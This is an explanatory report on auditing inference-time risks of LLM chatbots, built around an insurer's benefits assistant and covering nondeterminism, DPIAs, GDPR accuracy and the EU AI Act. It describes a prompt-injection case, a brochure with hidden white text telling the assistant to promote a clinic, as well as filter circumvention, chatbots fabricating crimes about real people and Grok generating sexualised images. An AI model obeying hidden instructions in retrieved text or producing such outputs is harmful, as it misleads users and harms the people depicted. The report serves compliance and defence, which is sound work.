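# Compliance and audit for risks that arise from AI model behaviour at inference time

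## What is a risk that arises while a model is in use?

Compliance is the work an organisation does to follow the law, the standards it has adopted and its own rules, and to show others that it does. When software handles personal data, most of this work consists of recording what data the organisation collects, where it goes, who can see it and how long it is kept. Large language models, which are networks trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, create a different kind of risk. A company can store every record correctly and still run a chatbot that tells a customer something false. Such risks arise at inference time, when a trained model is in use and producing outputs.

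Suppose a health insurer offers its members a chatbot, the benefits assistant, which answers questions from the insurer's policy documents and handles 200,000 conversations a month. The insurer pays an AI company for access to the company's model through an API (application programming interface), which lets the insurer's software send text to the company's servers and get text back. The main hazard is a wrong denial, in which the assistant tells a member that the plan does not cover a treatment when it does. That member may never file a claim, in which case nobody at the insurer learns of the error. If the assistant instead says that the plan covers a treatment when it does not, the mistake comes to light when the member files a claim and the insurer refuses it. At one wrong denial in every 10,000 conversations, twenty members a month would receive one.

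### How an output comes about

Suppose a member asks whether her plan covers physiotherapy after knee surgery. The insurer's software first assembles a longer text, called the context. It starts with instructions she never sees, such as an order to answer only from the policy documents. The software then adds passages found by searching those documents (engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation), the earlier messages in the conversation, and finally her question. The model answers using only this context and what training has left in its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

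Software cuts the context into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model calculates a score for every token that could come next. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through this step with small numbers. Their example is a customer-support system with only four possible next tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, or deny the request. The model gives them scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores z into probabilities p:

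p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is a setting called the temperature. At T = 1, the four probabilities are 63.7, 20.2, 14.2 and 1.9 per cent. The software can take the top token every time, which is greedy decoding, or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is sampling. With sampling at T = 1, the system denies the request about once in fifty runs, although denial has the lowest score of the four. The denial rate falls to about 0.1 per cent at T = 0.5 and rises to 7.9 per cent at T = 2.

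The software then adds the chosen token to the context and repeats the calculation. A 200-word reply takes a few hundred such choices, and each one changes the probabilities of the tokens that follow. If the benefits assistant's reply begins "Your plan", a random choice between "covers" and "excludes" may determine what the rest of the paragraph says.

Before a finished reply reaches the member, it may pass through an output filter, a separate check that blocks, edits or flags the text. The company that supplies the model may also run its own checks. Anthropic ships its Claude Opus 5 model with classifiers that can refuse requests related to cybersecurity, and customers can arrange for a different model to answer refused requests. With that arrangement, some replies come from a model other than the one the customer chose.

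A model is the trained network, and an AI system is the model together with its instructions, filters, document retrieval, tools and interface. Barberá (2025) writes in *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations*, a guide for the European Data Protection Board's pool of experts, that these extra parts make the system riskier than the model alone.

### Why the same question can get different answers

When a chatbot gives different answers to the same question, the cause is usually sampling. Setting the temperature to zero, which in practice means greedy decoding, should remove the variation, but on many services it does not. In an experiment described in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Thinking Machines sent an open-weight model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the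 first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

The replies differed because the server's traffic from other users varied. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which numbers are added. Because computers round the numbers they add, a different order can change the last digits of a sum. When the two most likely tokens have nearly equal scores, that change can swap their ranking. Replacement code that fixes the order regardless of batch size made all 1,000 replies identical, though it ran more slowly. That code runs on the server, so a customer who reaches the model through an API cannot control whether it is used.

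In the Feynman case, both versions are true and the difference is harmless. For the benefits assistant, that would depend on where the near-ties occur. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the effect across several models and types of chip and found it negligible for tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1, but significant between about 0.2 and 0.8. Answers will therefore probably be least stable where the model is least certain, such as on an ambiguous exclusion clause, which is also where a member most needs a dependable answer. Models that write out their reasoning before replying are even more exposed. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that tiny rounding differences early in the reasoning can change the steps that follow and the accuracy of the final answer.

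Some current models do not allow a temperature of zero. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* directs developers to remove the temperature parameter whenever reasoning is on, and GPT-6 Astra has no option to turn reasoning off. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 returns an error if a request sets any temperature other than the default. Answers can also vary for reasons unrelated to arithmetic. If the insurer replaces a policy document overnight, or the provider updates the model, the member who repeats her question is asking a different system.

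This matters for compliance because much checking assumes repeatability. Regression suites, which rerun old test questions after a change, depend on it, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out, and so do set-ups in which one model grades another. A single correct reply shows that the system can answer correctly, but the insurer needs to know the failure rate, which is the share of interactions in which the system produces a defined wrong or harmful output.

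### A definition and its neighbours

An inference-time risk is a risk caused by a system's output or by the course of an interaction with the system. A risk belongs to this category if the harm would not have occurred had the output been different and the stored data, access rights and servers stayed the same.

The definition applies to the output of the whole system because outputs alone do not reveal which component produced a behaviour. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) proves this for a model that gives each possible token w the probability P(w), and any other set of probabilities Q(w) that uses only tokens the model could already produce. If the software adds log(Q(w)/P(w)) to each token's score before sampling, the system behaves exactly like a different model whose own probabilities are Q, and nobody can tell the two apart from outside. A definition that required the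 insurer to trace a wrong denial to the weights, the hidden instructions or the retrieved passages before classifying it would often be impossible to apply.

Three other kinds of risk fail the test. If the provider gathered medical records for training without a legal basis, that is a training-data risk, because the wrong exists even if the model never answers a question. If a thief copies the insurer's conversation logs, that is an ordinary data breach. The logs exist only because people used the assistant, but better replies would not have prevented the theft. In *Position*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) sort privacy incidents by the model's role and describe the model in such cases as "not directly involved". If the assistant goes offline on the last day of enrolment, that is an infrastructure failure, because there is no output to blame.

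A model sometimes repeats a passage from its training data word for word, and the passage may contain a stranger's telephone number. This risk arises partly in training and partly in use, because a different output would have prevented the disclosure but left the number in the training set. It seems best to count it as two risks, since the remedies differ. A filter may stop the number from appearing, but only the provider can deal with the training data. Researchers have studied such disclosures far more than other privacy risks that arise during use. Mireshghallah and Li reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025 and found that 92 per cent dealt with memorised training data or with protecting chats from direct leaks. Less than 8 per cent in total dealt with guessing traits from harmless text, leaks through autonomous agents or piecing together scattered public facts.

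### Four cases

The wrong denial clearly passes the test. The search found the right passage, the member was allowed to see it, and the servers worked, but the reply was false. The case is harder if the insurer left last year's policy in the document store and the assistant accurately repeated an outdated exclusion. A different output would still have spared the member, so the definition covers this case too. It should, because she is misled either way, although the document store is what needs fixing.

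A less obvious risk is that a model guesses private traits from harmless text. (Privacy researchers call such a guess an "inference", a separate sense from the one in "inference time".) *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a woman who asks a chatbot to help with a short email requesting sick leave. She has stated nothing about her health, her role or how she gets on with her manager, but a suitably prompted model can plausibly derive all three. Similarly, a member might ask the benefits assistant whether she may carry injection pens on a flight, and the reply might open "Because you have diabetes". That information would first appear in the model's output, with no database having held it and no one having leaked it.

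It is unclear how much harm this does. When Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users 215 inferences drawn from their own chat histories, the users were on the whole more curious than distressed, although most found at least one inference that made them uncomfortable. They objected to guesses that misrepresented them and to correct guesses that they did not want the system to hold. They were also markedly less willing to let advertisers or outside apps use the guesses than to let the platform use them. The sample was small, and regular ChatGPT users may be more at ease with it than an insurer's members would be. Once the system stores a guess or passes it on, the guess becomes personal data like any other and can be traced in the usual way, but this tracing misses the moment when the system first makes the guess.

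The definition mentions interactions as well as outputs because harmful advice can build up over a long conversation. For example, a member with chest pain might be worried about cost. Over six messages, the assistant tells her that her deductible resets in January, that urgent care costs more than an appointment, and that many people find the pain passes with rest. Each reply might pass a check on its own, but together they amount to advice to wait. Each reply also becomes part of the context for the next, so an early drift in tone or assumption carries forward. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable chatbot behaviour, includes 229 real conversations of two to five turns in which the first violation came after the opening turn. These conversations were selected for that pattern, so they show that it occurs but not how often. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive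 conversations* (2026) also describes safety updates for cases where risk emerges over time.

In the last case, a clinic sends the insurer a brochure containing white text on a white page, which instructs the assistant to recommend that clinic to everyone. The insurer adds the brochure to its document store, and the assistant retrieves it as it would any other document. Security specialists call this prompt injection, and it requires no stolen password or server break-in. It can work because the model receives instructions and quoted text in one sequence of tokens, and only its training and some markers in the text separate the two. OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive than earlier models to instructions in files, and strongly recommends that developers audit the files it can access. The case is both a security risk and an inference-time risk. If a system can also take actions,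 such as sending an email, hidden instructions can trigger those actions as well as distort an answer.

### The vocabulary of compliance

The AI company is the provider of the benefits assistant, which means it develops and supplies the model. The insurer is the deployer, which means it offers the assistant to its customers. The provider controls the weights and the servers, while the insurer writes the hidden instructions and chooses the documents. Neither sees everything the other does.

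A risk assessment, usually done before launch, sets out what could go wrong, how likely it is, how bad it would be and what the organisation will do about it. The best-known example in Europe is the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which Article 35 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires for high-risk processing of personal data. The DPIA was not designed with false answers in mind.

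A control is any measure meant to reduce a risk. For example, the insurer might install a filter that holds back each reply denying coverage until a second check has compared it with the policy. Auditors assess a control's design effectiveness and its operating effectiveness. Design effectiveness is whether the control would work if everyone followed it and it ran as intended. A filter that looks only for the words "not covered" is badly designed because it lets through "you would have to pay for this yourself". Operating effectiveness is whether the control did work throughout a given period. Even a well-designed filter fails this test if it was switched off for nine days in March. The risk that remains with controls in place is the residual risk, which someone at the insurer has to accept or reduce further.

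A system that samples its answers can respond differently to the same request, so an auditor learns less from one trial than with conventional software. If a conventional rule stops a clerk from opening a restricted file today, it will stop the same clerk tomorrow unless someone changes it. This difference is one reason why monitoring matters more here than in most compliance work. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, written for the US standards agency NIST, define monitoring broadly as any type of measurement, possibly continuous, and the post-deployment period as beginning once a system is in at least partial working operation. They argue that tests before release are valuable but mostly take place in controlled settings that cannot reproduce the variety of real use.

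In an audit, someone sufficiently independent of the work examines evidence against stated criteria. The insurer's own staff monitor the filter every day, and an auditor later checks whether the records support the insurer's claims about it. Certification adds a formal statement from an outside body that an organisation, product or process meets a named standard. The statement covers only the standard and scope it names, so the insurer can hold a valid certificate for information security while its assistant wrongly tells members that their physiotherapy is not covered.

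## What do assessments built on data flows miss?

A data-flow assessment such as the DPIA maps what data enters a system, where it goes, who sees it and how long the organisation keeps it. Article 35 of the GDPR requires a DPIA for large-scale processing of health data, so the insurer needs one if the benefits assistant serves members in the EU. The DPIA must contain at least a description of the planned processing and its purposes, a judgement on whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, an assessment of the risks to people, and the measures that will address those risks.

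### A DPIA for the benefits assistant

The insurer's privacy team might start by following one message through the system. A member types a question on her phone, the insurer's software adds passages from the policy documents, the provider's servers return a reply, and both companies may keep a copy. At each step the team asks who can read the text, for what reason and for how long. It then rates each risk by likelihood and severity, chooses measures to reduce it, and rates the risk that remains. If the remaining risk is high, the insurer has to consult the data protection regulator before launch.

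A much shortened result might look like this. The last column gives an event that would make each entry wrong.

| Entry | What the insurer writes | What would make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Data categories | Name, plan number, text of questions, including health details | The software also sends the model each member's claims history |
| Purpose | Answering members' questions about their cover | The marketing team mines the conversations to sell upgrades |
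| Recipients | The provider, a hosting company, the insurer's support staff | The provider passes conversations to an unlisted subcontractor |
| Retention | 90 days, then automatic deletion | Copies survive in a backup for a year |
| Risks | Theft of conversation logs; staff reading conversations without good reason | One member's letter can turn up in another member's answer |
| Measures | Encryption, access limits, a contract that bars the provider from training on the conversations | The access limits do not apply to contractors' accounts |

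An auditor could check most of these entries from contracts, settings and access lists, without reading a single reply.

Security audits have a similar focus. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a service company's controls, always including security, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. An auditor might pick 25 employees who left during the year and check whether each lost access on time, or compare a sample of software changes with the approvals on file. ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. The organisation assesses risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of its information, selects controls, and states which of the 93 controls in the standard's annex it applies and why. Integrity here concerns the information that the insurer holds, so a policy document can meet this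 requirement by being complete and unaltered even if the assistant misreports what is in it.

SOC 2's optional processing integrity category covers whether a system's processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised. It could in principle cover false answers, if the insurer had defined what counts as a correct answer and kept evidence of how often the assistant gives one. A SOC 2 report that covers only security does not include this check.

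The member who asks about physiotherapy after knee surgery and receives a wrong denial pays for treatment that her plan covers, or goes without it. Yet every entry in the DPIA is correct, and both security audits are clean. Her question went only to the listed recipients and served the listed purpose. The software encrypted it and deleted it after 90 days. Former employees had lost their access on time, and nobody had tampered with the policy. The deletion rule may even hide the error, because the insurer no longer has the conversation if she learns the truth from another member four months later.

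### Assumptions that fail when a model writes the reply

A DPIA describes processing before it begins, so it depends on somebody being able to specify the processing in advance. That is possible for a claims form with twelve fields, but the benefits assistant has a text box, and members decide what goes into it. One pastes in a hospital letter that names her son's psychiatrist, and another asks for help wording a grievance against his employer. The insurer described the processing as "answering members' questions about their cover", but the model will attempt many other tasks unless instructions or a filter stop it.

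The Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a committee that oversees Convention 108, a data protection treaty from 1981. In its *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026), the committee also observes that traditional assessments often focus on separate processing operations or clearly identifiable data flows. Systems built on language models may instead involve continuous interaction, several connected services, and adaptation through feedback from use.

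Data maps also miss personal data that a model produces by guessing facts a person never stated, because they are built on the assumption that new personal data enters a system only when someone collects it. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for attributes such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85 per cent of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human investigators. In one of their illustrations, a commuter complains about waiting to make a "hook turn", a manoeuvre associated with Melbourne, and the model names the city.

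Later work has moved from guessing traits to identifying people. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), which the Council of Europe committee cites, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues used language models to match pseudonymous accounts with other profiles of the same people, using ordinary text. In their best result, the method found 68 per cent of the true matches, and 90 per cent of the matches it proposed were correct. The best method without a language model found almost none of the true matches.

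Both experiments measured what a model can do for someone who sets out to profile people. They didn't measure how often a customer-service chatbot volunteers a guess, which probably depends heavily on the chatbot's instructions. But the results undermine the first row of the DPIA, because the insurer can no longer list its data categories by looking at what members type. The committee accepts the legal consequence that an organisation may process sensitive data indirectly even though it never meant to collect any. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar conclusion about the GDPR in 2022, when it held that data from which someone can deduce a person's sexual orientation counts as sensitive data.

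Personal data that a model produces can also be false. In August 2024, newspapers reported that a chatbot had linked a German journalist to the crimes he had covered as a court reporter. Barberá and Popa-Fabre (2025), in *Privacy and Data Protection Risks in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a report for the same Council of Europe committee, attribute the error to training, because the journalist's name appeared near accounts of crimes in many articles and models learn associations from words that occur together. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a press report, not an experiment. The chatbot, which PPC Land's *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* (2026) identifies as Microsoft's Bing Copilot, also searches the web, so it may have retrieved the articles while generating its answer.

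Either way, checks on the incoming data would probably not have helped. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft from the EU's data protection authorities, recommend that companies protect accuracy by scraping reliable sources, recording the date and validating the data before training. This is sensible advice for collecting training data, which is what the guidelines cover. But a true, dated trial report in a reputable newspaper would meet all of these recommendations, and the false statement came from combining such reports.

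This kind of error led to a formal complaint in Norway. Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, and it replied that he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story was invented, though it included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. In March 2025 a privacy group complained on his behalf to Norway's data protection authority, arguing that OpenAI had breached the GDPR's accuracy principle. By then ChatGPT could search the web and no longer told the story, but the group argued that the false information might remain inside the model. The complaint shows how a person can invoke the accuracy principle against an output, but it presents only one party's case and doesn't settle how regulators will apply the principle.

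Pre-launch checks are worth recording in a DPIA only if the system later behaves as it did during the checks, and a system that samples its answers may behave differently. Suppose the insurer's system wrongly denies coverage in one of every 10,000 answers. If the insurer tries 50 coverage questions before launch, it has about a 0.5 per cent chance of seeing a wrong denial. The Council of Europe committee treats the possibility of many outputs from one input as a reason to build continuous evaluation into governance.

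If the insurer reopens its DPIA only when someone proposes a design change, it also assumes that the risk stays constant between those changes. But the provider may update the model behind the same API. People may ask questions during enrolment season that nobody asked in spring. Staff may add an exclusion to the policy documents and regard it as routine editing. None of these events changes the data-flow map, and the insurer may not even learn of the model update. Barberá and Popa-Fabre note that companies which rent a model as a service commonly lack its documentation and detailed evaluation results, and so are responsible for risks "they cannot detect or control".

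### Does the law already cover false outputs?

A privacy lawyer could fairly object that these problems come from badly written DPIAs. The accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct what is wrong. Personal data means any information relating to an identifiable person, whatever its origin, so if the assistant tells a logged-in member "Your plan excludes physiotherapy", that statement plausibly qualifies as soon as the assistant writes it. Article 35 also requires an assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms, which include much more than leaks. The insurer could add wrong denials to the risk row, and a careful privacy officer would do so.

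Article 35(11) of the GDPR also requires the organisation to review, where necessary, whether its processing still matches the DPIA, and at least when the risk changes. Europe's data protection authorities wrote in their 2017 guidelines that carrying out a DPIA is a continual process.

The Council of Europe committee interprets its own treaty along the same lines. In the May 2026 draft, it takes the view that accuracy applies to generated outputs as well as datasets, that an entirely invented statement about an identifiable person may still be personal data, and that risk assessment has to continue throughout a system's life. The committee presents these as readings of existing principles, and according to PPC Land, the August version adds a statement that the guidelines create no new rights or obligations. If the committee is right, organisations already had these duties before anyone drafted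 guidance about language models.

This argument is strong, but it relies on someone noticing that the risk has changed. Article 35(11) applies when the risk changes but includes no method for detecting the change. Since wrong denials are seldom discovered unless someone looks for them, an insurer that never measures its failure rate can believe that nothing has changed and no review is due. The "every reasonable step" standard also gives the insurer no way to tell whether twenty wrong denials a month is acceptable or a breach.

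### What organisations do in practice

For their 2025 report, Barberá and Popa-Fabre interviewed model developers, companies that deploy models, security testers, regulators, start-ups and research organisations, and supplemented the interviews with a questionnaire. Formal risk management mostly took place at the start of a project and at deployment. Only a few organisations assessed risk systematically at every phase, including after release. Companies commonly kept logs for debugging and incident review, but rarely used them for structured privacy audits. They mostly evaluated models with off-the-shelf benchmarks that measured performance and had no privacy criteria.

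Several private companies, including some large technology firms, tended to treat data security as the whole of data protection. Some had their legal departments assess data protection separately from the technical teams. This separation makes a DPIA like the one above easy to produce, since lawyers can describe recipients and retention periods without knowing how often the system gives a false answer. Most organisations did not formally estimate how likely or how severe a privacy harm would be, and some skipped that step and went straight to countermeasures. The GDPR itself describes risk in terms of likelihood and severity, so the shortfall here is clearly in organisations' practice.

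The interviews are weak evidence for anything more precise. Barberá and Popa-Fabre acknowledge that their sample was less representative than they would have liked because of limited time and interviewee availability. PPC Land reports that six organisations agreed to be named and that most participants asked for anonymity, so an outsider cannot judge how closely the participants resemble a health insurer. Another limitation is that the questions concerned privacy, which an organisation could have managed poorly while checking its chatbot's answers well, or the reverse.

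What regulators emphasise may influence what companies write down. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, draws lessons from the regulator's supervision of AI between 2021 and 2025 and devotes a chapter to proactive and ongoing monitoring. Its observations on AI technologies have headings for transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none for accuracy. Headings are weak evidence of priorities, since accuracy can come up under several of them. But a company that used the list as a checklist would focus mostly on how it obtains and justifies data.

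### Guidance that tries to close the gap

The most detailed attempt to adapt the DPIA is Barberá's April 2025 guide. The European Data Protection Board commissioned it, but it does not represent the Board's position. Barberá first traces the data flows separately for different ways of supplying a model, because a company that rents access through an API sees different data from one that runs the model itself. The organisation then identifies risks, estimates the probability and severity of each, chooses measures, and decides whether the residual risk is acceptable. After launch, it keeps a register of risks and monitors the system for new ones. Barberá works through three examples, including a chatbot for customer queries.

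She presents the method as a complement to the DPIA, not a replacement. For the insurer, its main advantage is that the assessment continues after launch. But it is a method for privacy and data protection risks, and a wrong denial is harder to classify as one than a leaked conversation. The insurer would have to include wrong denials under the accuracy principle or rate them in a separate assessment of output risks.

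The Council of Europe's guidelines grew out of Barberá and Popa-Fabre's report and are still changing. In the May draft, an organisation applies four steps to both the model and the system around it: identify, assess, mitigate and monitor. The committee insists that completing an assessment does not make processing lawful, and that some uses should not go ahead. In the August version, as PPC Land describes it, the stages of a system's life include "significant modification" and decommissioning. The committee also warns in that version that intermediate steps may involve personal data even when the initial input and final output contain none. A map that shows only what enters and leaves would miss those steps.

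The guidelines have limited legal force. The Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2026) on the committee's June meeting records that members discussed the draft and invited written comments by 25 June, with the next plenary due on 18–20 November. According to PPC Land, the agenda for a preparatory meeting in September did not commit the committee to an adoption date. The guidelines interpret a modernised treaty, Convention 108+, which had 34 ratifications by June and was not yet in force. For a company under the GDPR, the draft is mainly useful as an indicator of what regulators may come to expect. Simmons & Simmons' *Council of Europe draft LLM guidelines* (2026), a law firm's briefing, argues this because the GDPR rests on the same core principles.

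Most of the gap therefore seems to be in practice rather than in the law. The GDPR already allows the insurer to list wrong denials as a risk, and arguably requires it to. It also requires a review when that risk changes. The insurer usually lacks a measurement of the assistant's answers and a person whose job is to act on it. More detailed guidance could help with both, but a legal duty to write another document probably would not.

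A smaller part of the gap is in the law itself, because the accuracy principle applies only to personal data. Suppose someone who has not logged in asks whether the insurer's standard plan covers physiotherapy, and the assistant wrongly says no. The reply is a false statement about a product and is hard to describe as inaccurate information about the person who asked. She may lose as much money as the member who had logged in, but her protection would have to come mainly from laws other than data protection law, such as insurance and consumer law or the EU's AI Act.

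## What does the law require of a model once it is in use?

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems mainly according to their use. It bans a few practices, places heavy duties on high-risk systems, and requires companies to disclose when people are dealing with a chatbot or synthetic content. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, such as the one behind the benefits assistant. The Act dates from 2024, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed most of the high-risk duties and added a ban.

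A system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, and risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. Duties for these systems start on 2 December 2027. Annex I covers AI in products that already need a safety assessment by an outside body, such as many medical devices, and duties for those systems start on 2 August 2028. Legislators chose the later dates because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready.

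Explaining what a policy covers is not on the Annex III list, so the benefits assistant is probably not high-risk. If the insurer built a second version that asked applicants about their health and quoted each of them a premium, that version would be high-risk. The insurer would also carry most of the duties itself, because under the Act a company that has a system built and puts it into service under its own name is the system's provider, even if another company supplied the model.

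### Duties on high-risk systems

The 2026 amendments changed when the articles on risk management, logs, human oversight and accuracy start to apply, but not their wording. Article 9 requires the provider to manage risk throughout the system's life. The provider identifies known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimates how they could arise in normal use and foreseeable misuse. It then adds any risks revealed by data from real use, takes measures to address the risks, and judges whether the residual risk is acceptable. The GDPR has no method for noticing that a risk has changed, and using data from real use partly makes up for this.

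The provider must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it defined beforehand. For the premium version, the insurer might allow at most one wrong quote in 5,000, and would have to write this limit down before seeing the results. The Act lets the provider choose the number, whereas a Chinese national standard sets numerical pass marks.

Under Article 15, a high-risk system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently throughout its life. For a system that samples its answers, a stable failure rate is a more workable reading of "consistently" than identical text. The provider declares the accuracy level and metrics in the instructions for use, which gives an auditor a specific claim to check. The cybersecurity requirement covers inputs designed to make a model err, which plausibly include instructions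 hidden in a brochure. But until technical standards define "appropriate", a provider can declare a low level of accuracy and argue that it suits the system's purpose.

Article 12 requires systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime, in enough detail to identify risky situations and support monitoring. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. The insurer committed in its DPIA to deleting conversations after 90 days. That might not conflict with the six-month minimum, because Article 12 describes what logs are for and, for most systems, does not list what they must contain. The insurer could keep the time, the model version and the premium for six months and delete the conversation on day 90. But a log with so little detail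 probably would not reveal a wrong quote.

Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Reading all 200,000 conversations a month at one minute each would take 3,333 hours, or about 21 full-time staff. The Act requires oversight in proportion to the risk, so reviewing a sample of conversations and having a working stop button could be enough for a low-stakes system, but would be harder to defend for one that sets people's premiums.

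Article 72 covers post-market monitoring, the Act's term for a provider's monitoring after release. The provider must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, and use the data to check that the system still meets the high-risk requirements. A provider that only counts complaints would miss errors that nobody reports, including almost all of the wrong denials, and would probably fall short of the duty to collect data "actively" if its system were high-risk. The monitoring must follow a written plan. The amendments removed the Commission's power to impose a binding template for that plan and instead require it to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

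### When does the monitoring duty start?

Article 72 applies from the Act's general date of 2 August 2026, earlier than the other high-risk duties. The amended Article 113 postpones only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III (Articles 6 to 27), and Article 72 is in Chapter IX. FPF (2026), a think tank on privacy and technology, notes in its timeline of the Act that the amendments left the general date unchanged.

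For AI in regulated products, the amendments moved the formal start date earlier. The original Article 113 postponed the classification of these systems "and the corresponding obligations" to August 2027, but the new wording no longer mentions the obligations. The policy tracker entry *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, from Digital Policy Alert, therefore lists the monitoring and incident-reporting duties for most of these products as in force since 2 August 2026.

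Article 72's early date probably has little practical effect. The article binds providers of high-risk systems, but Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is postponed. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, and the duty to write that documentation is postponed too. Amended Article 111(2) supports the same conclusion because it exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the Chapter III duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. It would be odd if a provider had to monitor such a system in 2026 but no longer had to in December 2027. A regulator could still argue that Article 72 applies independently of the postponed provisions. The insurer could reasonably plan for December 2027, but it would need to start collecting data earlier to have anything to analyse by then.

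### The ban on non-consensual sexual imagery

At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok produced over about eleven days. It estimated that about three million of the full set were sexualised, including 23,000 of children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The New York Times (2026) made a more conservative estimate of 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

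X restricted the feature on 14 January 2026, though the separate Grok app reportedly continued to undress people in images. On 26 January the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the investigation would examine whether X had properly assessed and mitigated the risks of adding Grok to its platform.

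The Commission's proposed amendments to the AI Act, published in November 2025, did not include a ban on such images. Legislators added one during negotiations. The Grok episode probably helped prompt the ban, but this is inferred from the timing, since the final text mentions "nudification" applications but not Grok.

The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers child sexual abuse material, and realistic images, video, audio or similar material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The ban is narrower than the category behind the three million estimate, which also included images of people in underwear or swimwear, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. An image of an adult in a bikini falls outside the ban if it shows no intimate parts or sexual activity.

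A company that supplies a system built to make such material breaks the ban whatever safeguards it adds. Under the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a company that supplies any other system breaks the ban only if two conditions both hold. The first is that the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification. The second is that the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent the material and to correct observed or reported misuse.

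The quality of a safeguard can therefore decide whether a product is legal. Suppose two companies offer the same image model, which can undress a person in a photograph. One blocks such requests, checks each finished image and closes loopholes when users report them, while the other only forbids the practice in its terms of service. The first product may be lawful, but the second probably is not. The recitals, which explain a regulation and precede its articles, confirm that providers may develop the underlying capability. They list possible safeguards, including refusal training, output filters and abuse detection.

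It is unclear how often a system must fail before the outcome counts as "reproducible". Suppose a filter lets through one forbidden request in 1,000. A user who tries once will almost certainly fail, but a script that tries 1,000 times has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A sensible test would consider both the failure rate per attempt and the number of attempts a determined user can make, but the Regulation includes no such calculation. The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while Recital 12 accepts measures that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Recitals guide interpretation but cannot override an article, so a company that relies on the softer wording takes a risk.

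A safeguard can also stop being adequate without anyone changing it. Under Recital 12, adequacy depends on the state of the art and on known or foreseeable misuse. If someone publishes a phrase that defeats the filter and the company does nothing, a previously lawful system may become unlawful. The company therefore has to watch for ways around its filter and keep evidence that it fixed them. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

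Testing these safeguards raises a legal problem, because a successful attack on a filter for child abuse material produces the material. Recital 13 accepts red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, but makes this depend on defences under national law. Before testing in any country, an auditor would have to confirm that such a defence exists there.

The rule is simpler for organisations and people who only use a system. They must not use it for the purpose of making the material. Accidental output does not break this rule, and neither does lawful use of a poorly protected system.

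### Duties on the largest models

The AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning very capable models whose risks could spread widely through the products built on them. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft, and track and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. The duties continue after release because Article 55 expressly covers risks that stem from a model's use.

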